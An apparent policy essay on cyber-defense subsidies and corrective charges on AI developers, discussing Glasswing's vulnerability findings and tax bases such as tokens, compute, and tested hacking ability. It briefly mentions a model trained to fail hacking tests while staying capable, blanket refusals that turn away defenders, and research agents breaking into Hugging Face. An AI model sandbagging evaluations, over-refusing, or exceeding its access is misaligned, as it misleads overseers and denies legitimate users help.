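The problem is worse in computer networks, because a virus can copy itself to every machine, while a bomb explodes only once. With the same probabilities, protecting one computer is worth $200 if all the others are secure. By their formula, it is worth about $77 if there are nine other computers, all unprotected, and about $1 if there are 49. In the larger network, the first owner to act would need a subsidy of nearly the full $185. In later work, Heal and Kunreuther showed that securing a critical group can persuade everyone else to follow, and that the smallest such group is also the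 cheapest to secure. Even that group may not be very small, though. In the ten-computer example, the last owner buys protection only after the other nine have.

The model assumes that a second infection does no further damage, so protecting a computer seems almost pointless when its neighbors are insecure. This exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a hospital that could suffer two separate breaches in a year still gains by preventing one of them.

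In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses the example of a city wall to examine whose effort matters. If the city's safety depends on the total work on the wall, the person who gains most per dollar of effort does all the work and everyone else free rides. If safety depends on the wall's lowest point, the least motivated builder determines how safe the whole city is. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one builder is enough.

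The security of a group of clinics on a shared network often depends on the worst-protected clinic. Extra money for the best-protected one achieves nothing while attackers can get in through the worst. Searching shared software for flaws depends more on the best effort, since one very good search can help everyone. Varian finds that making the least-cost avoider bear the whole cost of a failure works when security depends on total effort, but not when it depends on the weakest link, because then everyone has to make an effort. AI developers may also be in a weakest-link situation. If several models are equally good at hacking, an attacker can use whichever has the weakest safeguards.

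### Do attackers simply move on?

The best evidence on displacement comes from car theft. Lojack is a small hidden radio transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. There is no sticker on the window, so a thief can't tell which cars have one. Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack was available. After its introduction, theft rates fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*.

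Because thieves had to fear every car, people who hadn't bought the device benefited too. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an additional device was worth up to 15 times its cost to society, but that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Insurers gave discounts for installing it, but these were far too small to make up the difference. This is a fairly extreme example of the case in the second row of the table.

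In Mexico, the same device had the opposite effect on other car owners. Ford installed it in new cars of certain models in certain states, and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of the equipped cars fell by about 55 percent, but that an increase in thefts of unequipped cars in neighboring states offset most of this decline. The increase was especially large for the same Ford models, which were sold without the device in those states. He found no significant change in thefts in distant states, or among other cars in the states where Ford had introduced the device.

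The two countries differ in many ways besides advertising, including how well their police work, so this isn't a perfect experiment. But the explanation is convincing, because a thief can avoid protected cars only if he can recognize them. Displacement can also be partial. *Alarming Behavior*, a thesis on burglar alarms, measures how much alarms divert burglars to homes without them, and still concludes that alarms probably do more good than harm.

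Like car thieves, cyberattackers move from a secured target to another only if they can't attack them all. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many poorly protected companies have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce. If a gang has time to attack only 10 of 100 vulnerable companies, securing one of the 10 frees it to attack another. If AI lets the gang attack all 100 at once, securing one doesn't shift the attack to another. Automation could therefore reduce displacement while increasing the total number of attacks, which would strengthen the case for subsidizing defense. Some displacement would remain as long as people still have to negotiate ransoms and launder the money. Espionage differs because a government that wants one company's secrets will not be satisfied with another's.

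### Which defenses deserve the money?

*Patching shared code* is the clearest case. A volunteer who maintains a free software library may gain almost nothing by fixing a flaw in it, while thousands of companies benefit, so in the test above, b is close to zero and s is very large. But a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so s can be negative for companies that don't install it in time. Money for writing patches will do much more good if there is also money to help slow organizations install them.

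*Visible hardening of a single site* often fails the test. An attacker can scan the internet for servers that run outdated software and skip the ones that don't, much as Mexican thieves could skip the advertised Fords. A large bank has good reason to pay for this protection itself. A company that many others depend on, such as the payment processor Change Healthcare, is an exception. Better protection there might have diverted the attackers, quite possibly to a company whose failure would have hurt far fewer people.

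*Backups* let a company restore its files without paying a ransom. Most of the benefit goes to the owner, so large companies should need no subsidy to keep them. Others benefit too, because a hospital with good backups reopens sooner, and every victim that refuses to pay makes ransomware less profitable. Attackers usually can't see whether a target has good backups, so backups, like the hidden tracker, should discourage attacks in general. This is a reasonable case for subsidizing backups at a small clinic that would otherwise go without them, but a weak one for paying every company that has them. Backups also don't stop a thief from publishing stolen records.

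Subsidizing the same product can therefore be justified at one organization and not at another. A general tax credit for "cybersecurity spending" would cover everything in the table, including the first row.

### Who enters and who leaves?

A defender subsidy can change the size of two groups, the attackers and the companies they attack.

Better defenses should drive some attackers out. Suppose an attempted attack costs $50, succeeds one time in ten and earns $1,000 when it succeeds. The attacker makes an average of $50 per attempt. If better defenses lower the success rate to 4 percent, he loses an average of $10 per attempt, so he quits or looks for an easier target. But if AI has also cut the cost of an attempt to $5, he still makes an average of $35, and the success rate would have to fall below half a percent to stop him. Varian similarly finds that, with one attacker and one defender,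 the attacker gives up if the ratio of his costs to his potential gain is higher than the ratio of the defender's costs to her potential loss. AI can lower costs for both, so its overall effect depends on whose costs fall further.

The victims' side looks more like the factory example. Suppose a start-up plans to sell internet-connected heart monitors. For each customer, it would earn $120 a year before cyber costs, spend $100 on security and still lose $30 to attacks, while hospitals would lose another $20 to attacks that exploit its weaknesses. The start-up would lose $10 per customer, so it stays out, which leaves society $30 per customer better off than if it had entered. With a security subsidy of $40 per customer, it would make a $30 profit and enter. The subsidy might give existing companies exactly the right incentive to protect themselves and still attract newcomers that society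 would be better off without.

This effect is probably much weaker than it is for polluters. The abatement subsidy in the factory example cut production costs by 18 percent, whereas security is a small part of most companies' costs. Cryptocurrency exchanges may be an exception because theft is one of their main risks. A government could limit the problem by requiring a basic level of security before paying for anything further, or by excluding new companies, though that would also exclude new clinics.

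Unlike a corrective charge, a subsidy to defenders such as hospitals doesn't make AI developers pay for the harm their models do. Developers therefore have no more reason than before to improve their safeguards or hold back a dangerous model. If defenders become safer, each model does less harm, but its developer still isn't charged for the harm that remains.

### Is the market failing in the first place?

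All of this assumes that companies now buy too little protection. Dourado, writing for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, thinks policymakers assume this too easily. He argues that an externality alone doesn't prove that a market has failed, because people often find ways to deal with it. For 20 years economists used beekeepers and apple growers as an example of neighbors who benefit each other without payment. Then one economist asked some of them and learned that growers routinely paid for pollination.

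Dourado's main argument is that a subsidy should be judged by what additional security spending would achieve. The first $100 a power company spends on security may protect a whole region, but the company will spend that much anyway to protect itself. If the next $100 would protect only the company, the region's benefit from the first $100 is no reason for a subsidy. Dourado cites a 2004 survey in which 63 percent of financial firms had increased their security budgets over the previous year, and an estimate from 2000 that security brought companies lower returns than other investments in technology. He found that critics could name few worthwhile precautions that companies were neglecting. He expected that a tax credit would mainly lead companies to relabel existing employees as "security personnel".

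He is right about the test, which is the same as asking whether b < c < b + s, but his evidence is weaker. Rising budgets don't show whether spending is high enough, and security that mainly protects other people would also bring the company a low return. Neglected precautions have also become easier to name. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

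These figures show that defenses are weak, but the case for a subsidy also depends on why. Murphy and Stone suggest that many companies expected attackers not to bother with them. If AI makes that expectation wrong, the companies have a private reason to spend more, and a clear warning might do as much good as a subsidy. Murphy and Stone also note that companies are rarely liable for the losses a breach causes customers and society, which a warning won't change.

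*Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) gives two examples of harm to outsiders. A ransomware attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 led to emergency declarations in 17 states. In 2016, teenagers used a program called Mirai to take over hundreds of thousands of webcams and other devices, then disrupted large parts of the internet in North America with them.

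Mirai is the stronger example. The owner of a hijacked webcam might never notice, so b was almost zero, while changing the factory password took a few minutes and would have helped everyone else. But it's a poor case for subsidizing webcam owners, because the manufacturers could have shipped the devices without a shared password far more cheaply. Colonial is less clear, because the company lost a lot of money itself and we can't tell from the attack whether it had misjudged its own risk or had correctly ignored everybody else's.

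Healey and colleagues admit that research on cyber market failures consists mostly of anecdotes, and they want regulators to show that a failure exists before writing rules to fix it. The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Dourado accepts that regulated utilities may spend too little on security, though he blames the regulation. The August open letter also calls for governments to help water utilities, among others. The evidence for paying for particular defenses at particular organizations is much stronger than the evidence that everyone underspends.

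### What if the money goes to AI developers?

A hospital may well spend its subsidy on an AI tool that searches its systems for flaws. Some of the money would then go to a company whose models can also help attackers. Governments could also pay developers directly to build such tools. In either case, a more capable model becomes more profitable, so the entry problem from the factory example applies here too.

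Suppose a developer could build a model that is very good at finding flaws for $100 million, and expects customers to pay $90 million for it. It won't go ahead without help. Suppose the model would also reduce other people's losses by $60 million, because its customers would fix software that everyone uses. If the developer released it as an open-weight model, attackers could use it to do an extra $80 million of harm. The effect on others would be a net loss of $20 million, so a subsidy that got the model built would leave society $30 million worse off. If the developer could instead limit the model to vetted defenders, and attackers managed only $20 million of extra harm, the same subsidy would leave society $30 million better off. (This assumes that customers pay the full $90 million either way.)

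Restricted access, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, is therefore a much better candidate for public money than releasing a powerful model to everyone. How much better depends on how long the restriction lasts and whether attackers can already get an equally good model elsewhere.

A government can reduce the risk by paying hospitals for a result, such as installing urgent patches within two days, and letting them choose how to achieve it. Some would buy AI tools, while others would hire a technician or replace an old server. Vouchers that hospitals could spend only on one developer's model would be much closer to a subsidy for that developer.

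## What do cyber defense subsidies achieve?

A government can use economic theory to identify which defenses deserve a subsidy, but not to work out how much the subsidy would achieve across a whole economy. Two studies from 2026 try to estimate this with models. AI companies have also been giving defenders money and tools since April, and there are some early results.

### What happens when the state pays for security staff?

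Baksy and Caratelli (2026), in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, modeled an economy in which companies and attackers respond to each other. Founders pay a fixed cost to start a company and only then learn how productive it will be. Each company hires ordinary workers and, if it wants protection, security staff. Attackers pay a small cost to look for targets, and they choose what size of company to go after. An attacker who finds one sees how well protected it is and decides how much effort to spend, up to a limit. He then succeeds with probability

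e^(a − c) ÷ (1 + e^(a − c))

where a is the strength of the attack and c is the strength of the defense. If the two are equal, he succeeds half the time. If the defense is one point stronger, he succeeds 27 percent of the time.

A company that is successfully attacked loses 27.5 percent of its output for a year, and the attacker keeps what the company loses. Attacks also lower every company's productivity, by about 1 percent when 1 percent of companies are under attack. This drop represents broken supply chains and failures in shared software. Baksy and Caratelli aimed for total losses of about four times the direct losses, a ratio they took from a study of the 2017 NotPetya attack.

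The model is fitted first to the US economy of 2000, which is assumed to have no cyber risk, and then to the economy of the 2020s. In the model, cyber risk lowers productivity by 0.62 percent, the number of new companies by 3.61 percent and output by 1.76 percent. Medium-sized companies are the most likely victims, because small ones aren't worth attacking and the largest protect themselves well.

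The government can then pay a fixed share of every company's security wages, funded by a tax on all companies' revenue. Output is highest when it pays 65 percent. (The paper's text once gives this rate as 0.65 percent, a misprint.) Below that rate, each increase makes companies safer, so more founders start one and everybody loses less productivity to attacks. Above it, attacks keep declining, but output falls because the tax discourages more founders than the extra safety attracts.

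In this model, cyber risk keeps worthwhile companies from entering the market, and a moderate subsidy brings some of them in. The subsidy in the factory example instead attracted factories that did more harm than good.

The subsidy looks less impressive as a way to buy security. At the 65 percent rate, companies employ only 11.5 percent more security staff. If wage rates don't change, a company that used to spend $100 on security wages now spends about $111.50. The state pays about $72.50 of that, or $6.30 for each extra dollar of security. Most of the money goes to staff the companies would have employed anyway. Hiring presumably rises so little because attackers retreat as defenses improve, which makes further security less valuable.

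The subsidy can still raise output despite this waste, because the money for existing staff just moves from one set of companies to another, and the real cost is the damage the tax does. But the gain has to be modest. Cyber risk costs this economy 1.76 percent of output, so even a subsidy that ended every attack for free would recover only about that much.

### When does the subsidy stop working?

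Baksy and Caratelli also considered two ways attackers might become more dangerous. In one, attackers find targets five times as efficiently. In the other, they can put five times as much effort into each attack.

| Economy | Companies under attack | Output | Best subsidy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020s benchmark | 0.62% | (baseline) | 65% |
| Attackers reach more companies | almost 8 times as many | almost 7% lower | about 80% |
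| Each attack is stronger | 13% more | about 2.5% lower | close to zero |

When attackers reach small and medium-sized companies as well as large ones, subsidizing security staff leads companies of every size to hire more. Harm to bystanders makes up about 70 percent of the lost output in this economy, so preventing attacks on the many smaller companies benefits everyone enough to justify a high tax.

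When each attack is stronger, attackers concentrate on the largest companies, which have the most to steal and whose defenses no longer stop the attacks. Those companies respond to the subsidy by hiring many security staff, and the state pays most of the cost with a tax that also falls on small companies. The subsidy therefore transfers money from small companies to large ones. This discourages people from founding companies and does little for anyone except the large companies, so output stays flat at low subsidy rates and drops quickly at higher ones.

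AI could make a generous subsidy look more or less suitable, depending on how it changes attacks. If it lets one gang attack a hundred companies at once, as Murphy and Stone expect, a generous subsidy looks right. It looks less suitable if AI models find unknown flaws in the software of well-defended targets such as banks. Rapid7 reported more incidents in October, but not more severe ones, which is closer to the first case, though that is only one company's experience.

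I would not rest much on the failure in the second case, however, because of how the model counts harm to bystanders.

In the model, productivity depends on the number of companies under attack, so an attack on a corner shop does as much damage to everyone else as an attack on Change Healthcare. Because there are few large companies, protecting them barely reduces that number. In reality, some of them would hurt the most outsiders if they failed. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that companies spend too little on prevention when failures can spread between them, and that the shortfall grows with how far a failure would spread. On that view, a subsidy should depend on a company's connections rather than the size of its security payroll.

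Baksy and Caratelli also tested bailouts, in which the government repays part of a victim's losses. Output falls at every bailout rate, and higher rates reduce it more. Companies that expect a bailout spend less on security, so more attacks succeed and everyone's productivity drops. The government also has to raise taxes to pay for the growing losses, which discourages new companies. This fits the older rule from pollution economics against compensating victims according to their damage.

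The model leaves out the usual reason for a bailout, which is to stop one company's collapse from ruining its suppliers. In the model, a company under attack does the same harm to others whether or not the government rescues it. The paper mentions Britain's £1.5 billion loan guarantee for Jaguar after a cyberattack, but that isn't quite a bailout in the model's sense, since the company still owes the money.

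### Can a few subsidized defenders protect everyone?

A much cheaper policy would be to subsidize a handful of defenders and hope that the rest copy them. *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an evolutionary game, a model in which players tend to imitate whoever is doing better rather than calculate the best choice. The model has 100 attackers, who choose whether to attack, and 100 defenders, who choose between strong defense with advanced AI tools and weak defense with basic ones.

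In the main example, strong defense costs 0.41 (in arbitrary units) and stops 82 percent of attacks, while weak defense costs 0.20 and stops 75 percent. After counting the benefits of staying safe and the losses from a breach, a defender under attack ends up with 0.165 from strong defense and 0.188 from weak defense. Weak defense therefore spreads, even though attackers lose money against strong defense and would stop attacking if every defender used it.

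Bashir and colleagues then add a few committed defenders, such as government agencies, who always use strong defense. Some others copy them, but keep giving up strong defense because of its high cost. If the government pays the committed defenders' whole cost, about six of them are enough for strong defense to take over.

In the model, six is the smallest number of subsidized defenders, out of 100, that raises the average payoff of strong defense above the 0.188 for weak defense. Subsidizing six adds 6/100 × 0.41, or about 0.025, to the average payoff of strong defense, raising it from 0.165 to 0.190. Subsidizing five would raise it only to 0.186.

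The policy therefore works because ordinary defenders respond to an average payoff that includes a subsidy they don't receive. A clinic that copies the subsidized agency still has to pay the full 0.41 itself, and while attacks continue its payoff is 0.165, less than before it switched. Organizations do copy each other's security practices, but they also tend to notice when a product costs twice as much. If the clinic notices that it is worse off, it will go back to weak defense.

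Bashir and colleagues checked their results in 10,000 games with randomly chosen costs and benefits. The average rate of successful attacks was 13.4 percent with no committed defenders, 10.8 percent with six unsubsidized ones and 8.8 percent with six subsidized ones. The total drop was about a third, but more than half of it came from commitment without any subsidy. Attempted attacks fell only from 39.3 to 36 percent, so the improvement came mostly from attacks failing more often.

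In the example with ten committed defenders, the subsidy adds no welfare once its cost to taxpayers is included. Bashir and colleagues present the rise in the average defender's welfare from 0.274 to 0.315 as a benefit of the policy, but their measure leaves out this cost. Paying 0.41 to ten defenders out of 100 costs 0.041 per defender, which is exactly the measured gain. The subsidy would make matters slightly worse if raising taxes also did some damage.

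The paper also concludes that supporting defenders works better than penalizing attackers. But it never simulates a penalty to compare with the subsidy, and in its simpler first model, attacks stop altogether once they become expensive enough.

Neither study can settle the choice between taxing and subsidizing, because neither includes an AI developer whom a government could charge. Baksy and Caratelli model households, companies and attackers, while Bashir and colleagues model only attackers and defenders. Both take the power of the attackers' tools as given, although a charge on developers would be meant to change it. In Baksy and Caratelli's model, if attackers became twice as efficient at finding targets, output would fall by close to a further 2 percent, about the same amount that cyber risk already costs. The model doesn't show how much of that loss a charge could prevent.

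### What have defenders received so far?

Bashir and colleagues see their results as support for *differential access*, the idea of giving trusted defenders better AI tools than everyone else. They credit the idea to a 2025 paper by Shaun Ee and colleagues. Their example is an agreement under which OpenAI supplied ChatGPT Enterprise to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. This is a subsidy, but Anthropic's programs are a closer match because ChatGPT Enterprise is mostly a general assistant for office work.

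Anthropic now offers several levels of access. Partners in Project Glasswing can use its Mythos models directly. Security teams that pass a vetting process get less powerful models with fewer restrictions. Companies on its enterprise plan can have Mythos scan their code, but they receive only a list of flaws and suggested patches, and cannot give the model other instructions. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), direct access is the most dangerous, because a customer who can only receive a patch can't ask for an exploit. This seems right, but it still matters whose code the customer scans, since a detailed description of an unpatched flaw would also help an attacker.

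*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 organizations had access to the Mythos model when Glasswing began in April. In its first update, Anthropic wrote that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. At a partner bank, Mythos helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic selected these examples, and they don't show how many attacks the program prevented. Companies of this size could have afforded to pay for the model, but in April they couldn't buy early access to it.

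Anthropic has given less to the volunteers and foundations that maintain open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free. By August it had donated $4 million directly to open-source security organizations. It then announced a separate $35 million fund, which pays in credits for using Claude rather than cash. The fund is for repairing flaws in widely used projects, automating that work, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack.

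OpenAI has also limited some of its cyber capabilities to defenders it trusts. Its largest announced gift is to Ukraine, through a program called Daybreak. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*, reports that the company pledged over $1 billion in subsidized tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Ukraine plans to use them to sort alerts and logs, respond to incidents, list its systems and check its code for flaws. Its consul general in San Francisco says the country faces about 6,000 cyberattacks a year. The pledge dates from September 23, and neither side announced any results with it.

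The billion dollars is also hard to compare with other spending. Supplying a token costs an AI company much less than customers pay for it, so a billion dollars in tokens might cost OpenAI far less than a billion. The tokens might also save Ukraine less than a billion, because subsidized tokens may not be free.

The US infrastructure law of 2021 provided $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity, and required states to pass at least 80 percent of their grants on to local governments. This rule ensures that the money reaches local governments, but not that they spend it on defenses they would otherwise have lacked.

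### Is it harder to find flaws or to fix them?

Glasswing has the most detailed public record of any of these programs, and it shows far more flaws found than fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software, he found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since early September, while the number of findings had grown by almost 12,000, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

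The figure of 217 is too low. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for November 2 counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the two counts, explains that only 217 of the 629 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. It also notes that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software.

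A mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserves the dashboard's first figures, from May 22. The counts from the two dates are more informative together than either is alone.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

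Maintainers have sped up repairs, and the share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled, but the backlog has tripled. They released patches for about 100 of these flaws a month over this period. At that rate, the November backlog would take almost four years to clear, even if no new reports arrived. Some reports will turn out to be false, which would shorten that time.

VulnCheck takes the ledger's rise in duplicates, from two to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding of the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also stresses that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. That could mean that the flaws were never very useful to attackers, or that defenders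 fixed them in time. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so each has a reason to prefer one reading.

They agree, however, that human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November 2, but the six outside security firms it uses had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step and says it hasn't yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

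Anthropic has avoided part of this problem by sending 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws to maintainers without an independent check, often because they asked for everything it had. This moves the checking to people who may have even less time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published by early November, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity, while nine still awaited assessment.

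That looks inconsistent with the outside firms' finding that 94.2 percent of the flaws they reviewed were real, but the firms reviewed only about a sixth of all findings and counted a flaw as real even if its maintainer would see no reason to fix it. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

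More reports can even lead to fewer repairs. Suppose a volunteer has 40 hours a month, and needs two hours to assess a report and another six to fix a real flaw. If she gets five reports and all are real, she fixes five flaws. If she gets 14 reports, half of them false, and assesses them all first, she has 12 hours left and fixes two. A subsidy for more searching would make her project less secure. Funding for checking reports before she sees them would help, as would paying her to work more hours.

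Some evidence suggests that checking AI findings before reporting them works. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. KIberblick's founder, who runs a small scanning service that confirms every flaw before reporting it, says that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings, compared with 12 percent of Anthropic's. The comparison isn't fair, because a small service can choose projects whose maintainers respond quickly, but the gap is very large.

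About 90 percent of the $39 million in Anthropic's donations and new fund is in credits for its model. Volunteers can't use credits for living expenses, but the credits can still ease the shortage if the model is used to check reports and write patches, not just to find more flaws. Even then, a person who knows the software has to decide whether a patch is safe to release. Anthropic's own scanning product requires a human to approve every patch.

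Anthropic also warns that its count of patches doesn't measure how widely people have installed them. Since a published patch points attackers to the flaw, releasing patches faster can leave the organizations that are slowest to install them worse off if installation doesn't speed up too.

### Does the help reach small organizations?

Most small organizations have no direct part in these programs. Anthropic later extended Mythos access to 150 more organizations, according to a report linked in Poireault's article, but even 200 is few compared with the hospitals, water utilities and medium-sized companies that attackers might target. In an incident database that Baksy and Caratelli use, companies with roughly 100 to 1,000 employees accounted for 16 percent of reported incidents in 2010 and nearly 36 percent in 2022.

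Vetting makes it harder to help the organizations with the weakest defenses. Anthropic is expanding access for organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but only if they meet strict security requirements. The requirements are sensible because the model could help attackers, who might steal access from a careless user. But they also exclude many of the organizations that most need better defenses. A town water utility with no security staff can't easily prove that it would keep the model secure, and it would have nobody to use it.

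Small organizations can benefit without passing any vetting if the help reaches them through products they already use. A clinic doesn't need Mythos if its patient-record software supplier has used it to fix flaws in that software and installs the fixes automatically. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products, which would help clinics that can afford them. For other clinics, the most useful subsidy may be one that pays for a technician to visit every month, install updates and check that the backups work.

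## What would a charge on expected AI harm be based on?

A charge on AI developers for expected harm needs a tax base, meaning something observable that rises and falls with the harm, because a government can't measure expected harm directly. Paying for a technician's monthly visit to a clinic doesn't raise this problem, because the government can count the visits.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) sets out three requirements for the base of a corrective tax. Officials must be able to check it against records, it should be close to the harmful activity, and the taxpayer must be able to reduce it. A charge that developers can't lower won't change their behavior. An AI charge could be based on the computing power a developer uses, the tokens it sells, its model's hacking ability in tests, the safeguards around the model or the decision to release it. The bases that are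 easiest to measure are the least related to hacking.

### Why not tax computing power or tokens?

Cloud companies already record how much computing power their customers use, and AI companies already bill by the token, so a government could start taxing either fairly soon. But either tax would apply to harmless uses, such as writing a speech, as well as harmful ones, such as writing an exploit.

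Tokens are a developer's output, and a tax on output gives the developer no reason to make each unit less harmful, as with Spulber's factories. Suppose a developer sells 100 trillion tokens a year and its model does $50 million of expected cyber harm, or 50 cents per million tokens. Better screening of customers' requests would cost $10 million and cut the expected harm to $20 million. Under a tax of 50 cents per million tokens, the developer owes $50 million with or without the screening, so it doesn't buy the screening. Under a charge equal to the expected harm, the screening would cut the developer's bill by $30 million, which is more than it costs. The token tax can reduce harm only by making tokens more expensive, which also discourages harmless uses.

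A tax on computing power could be even worse, because screening often means running a second model over every request, and the tax would make that more expensive. The tax would also fall as developers became more efficient. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that a company that halves the computation behind an answer halves its tax, even though the answer stays the same. They were writing about AI that replaces workers, but the same problem applies to exploits, which do no less damage when they take less computation to produce.

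The computing power used in training is a slightly better base, since larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. The European Union's AI Act already uses it as a rough sign of risk. But Faivre and Cen warn that developers will rearrange their work to stay just below any size threshold. A charge based on training compute would also be no lower for developers that add safeguards.

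Both taxes are also easy to avoid. According to Faivre and Cen, a tax on tokens sold would not cover training and would encourage companies to build their own models. A tax on rented computing time would encourage large firms to own their data centers, and a tax on data centers would encourage them to build abroad.

Irwin and colleagues add that a developer could misreport its token count, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways and outsiders can't see the tokens a model uses to reason. They propose that cloud companies check the reported count against their own logs. If that fails, the tax office would apply a standard rate for the type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Only the inspection would work today, because the other two methods are unsolved research problems. A company or hacker running an open-weight model on their own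 machines would escape all three.

Irwin and colleagues designed their tax to replace the revenue governments would lose if AI takes over people's jobs. About three quarters of American federal revenue comes from labor, according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*. They suggest charging a percentage of the token price, such as 10 percent, on sales to final users but not on sales between businesses. This is a reasonable way to raise revenue, but as a cyber charge it would exempt a criminal gang that bought access through a shell company.

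Most American proposals also have other aims. Faivre and Cen list a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies' stock. They also list a tax on data centers' electricity that Virginia lawmakers have approved. For models that are useful to both attackers and defenders, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits, but they accept that such a tax would fall on good and bad uses alike. The revenue could still fund the public agencies that would have to test the models.

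### Could the charge depend on what a model can do?

A model's tested hacking ability is much more closely related to the harm. Testers can give the model programs with known flaws and count how many it exploits. But defenders also pay for the ability to find flaws, so a developer that lowered its charge by reducing that ability would make the model less useful to them. Training the model to fail the test while staying good at similar work would be cheaper. Faivre and Cen see the same danger of gaming the test in tax reductions for models that do well on safety benchmarks.

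The government could keep its tests secret and change them often, but that takes skilled staff. In the United States, the natural candidate to run them is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress provided it with up to $10 million for 2026, according to Faivre and Cen, which is very little for an agency whose test results might determine charges of several hundred million dollars.

A model's ability sets only an upper limit on its expected harm, because safeguards determine how much of that ability a criminal can use. Suppose a model would add $500 million a year to expected attack losses if it answered every request, but its safeguards prevent 40 percent of that. A charge equal to the expected harm would be $300 million a year. If the developer improved the safeguards until they prevented 70 percent, the charge would fall to $150 million. A token tax doesn't give developers this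 incentive to improve safeguards.

It is hard to know whether the true figure is 40 percent or 70. Outside testers can try to trick the model and record how often they succeed, but a criminal may spend weeks on an attack that a paid tester tries for an afternoon. The result can also become worthless if someone publishes a new trick the next day. A developer could improve its score by refusing anything that resembles hacking, which would turn away defenders, so testers should also count refusals of honest requests. Safeguards should reduce the charge on open-weight models little or not at all, since users can often remove them.

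Release is the easiest of these to observe. A government can see whether a developer has given a model to 50 vetted organizations, sold it to everyone, or published it for anyone to download. It could charge little for a release to vetted organizations and a lot for a public download, which nobody can undo. The charge would encourage developers to start with a small release, which may be what the government wants, but also to split one large improvement into minor updates. It would also miss harm that happens before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's research agents.

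The best base would combine a model's ability, its safeguards and the number of people with access, but errors in the three estimates would compound. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, the actual harm behind a $300 million estimate could be anywhere from $37.5 million to $2.4 billion.

### Would it be easier to reward safety?

The law professor Yonathan Arbel doubts that American politicians will pass penalties for AI companies while they see AI as a race with China. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), he therefore proposes a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the 1983 credit for research into drugs for rare diseases. He also suggests a credit for customers, worth perhaps 10 percent of the price of each token from a model that has passed a safety certification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a similar credit in its *AI Security Tax Incentives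 Memo* (2025), worth 25 percent of spending on security research and responsible development.

Like an abatement subsidy, a credit for customers could make the industry grow. If use rose by 10 percent, total harm would fall only if certified models did at least 9 percent less harm per token, which any worthwhile certification should achieve.

Choosing the right developer to subsidize may be harder. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) found that subsidizing a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm. One plausible reason is that the money also strengthens the favored developer, and its rivals then cut corners to keep up.

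Arbel considers the difficulty of telling safety research from ordinary research the most serious objection. Many safety benchmark scores rise because models become more capable. He replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety credit. But developers could claim the credit without such schemes by relabeling work they would have done anyway, as Dourado expected with security staff. In cybersecurity, the same work may count as both safety and capability research, because teaching a model to find flaws helps both defenders and attackers.

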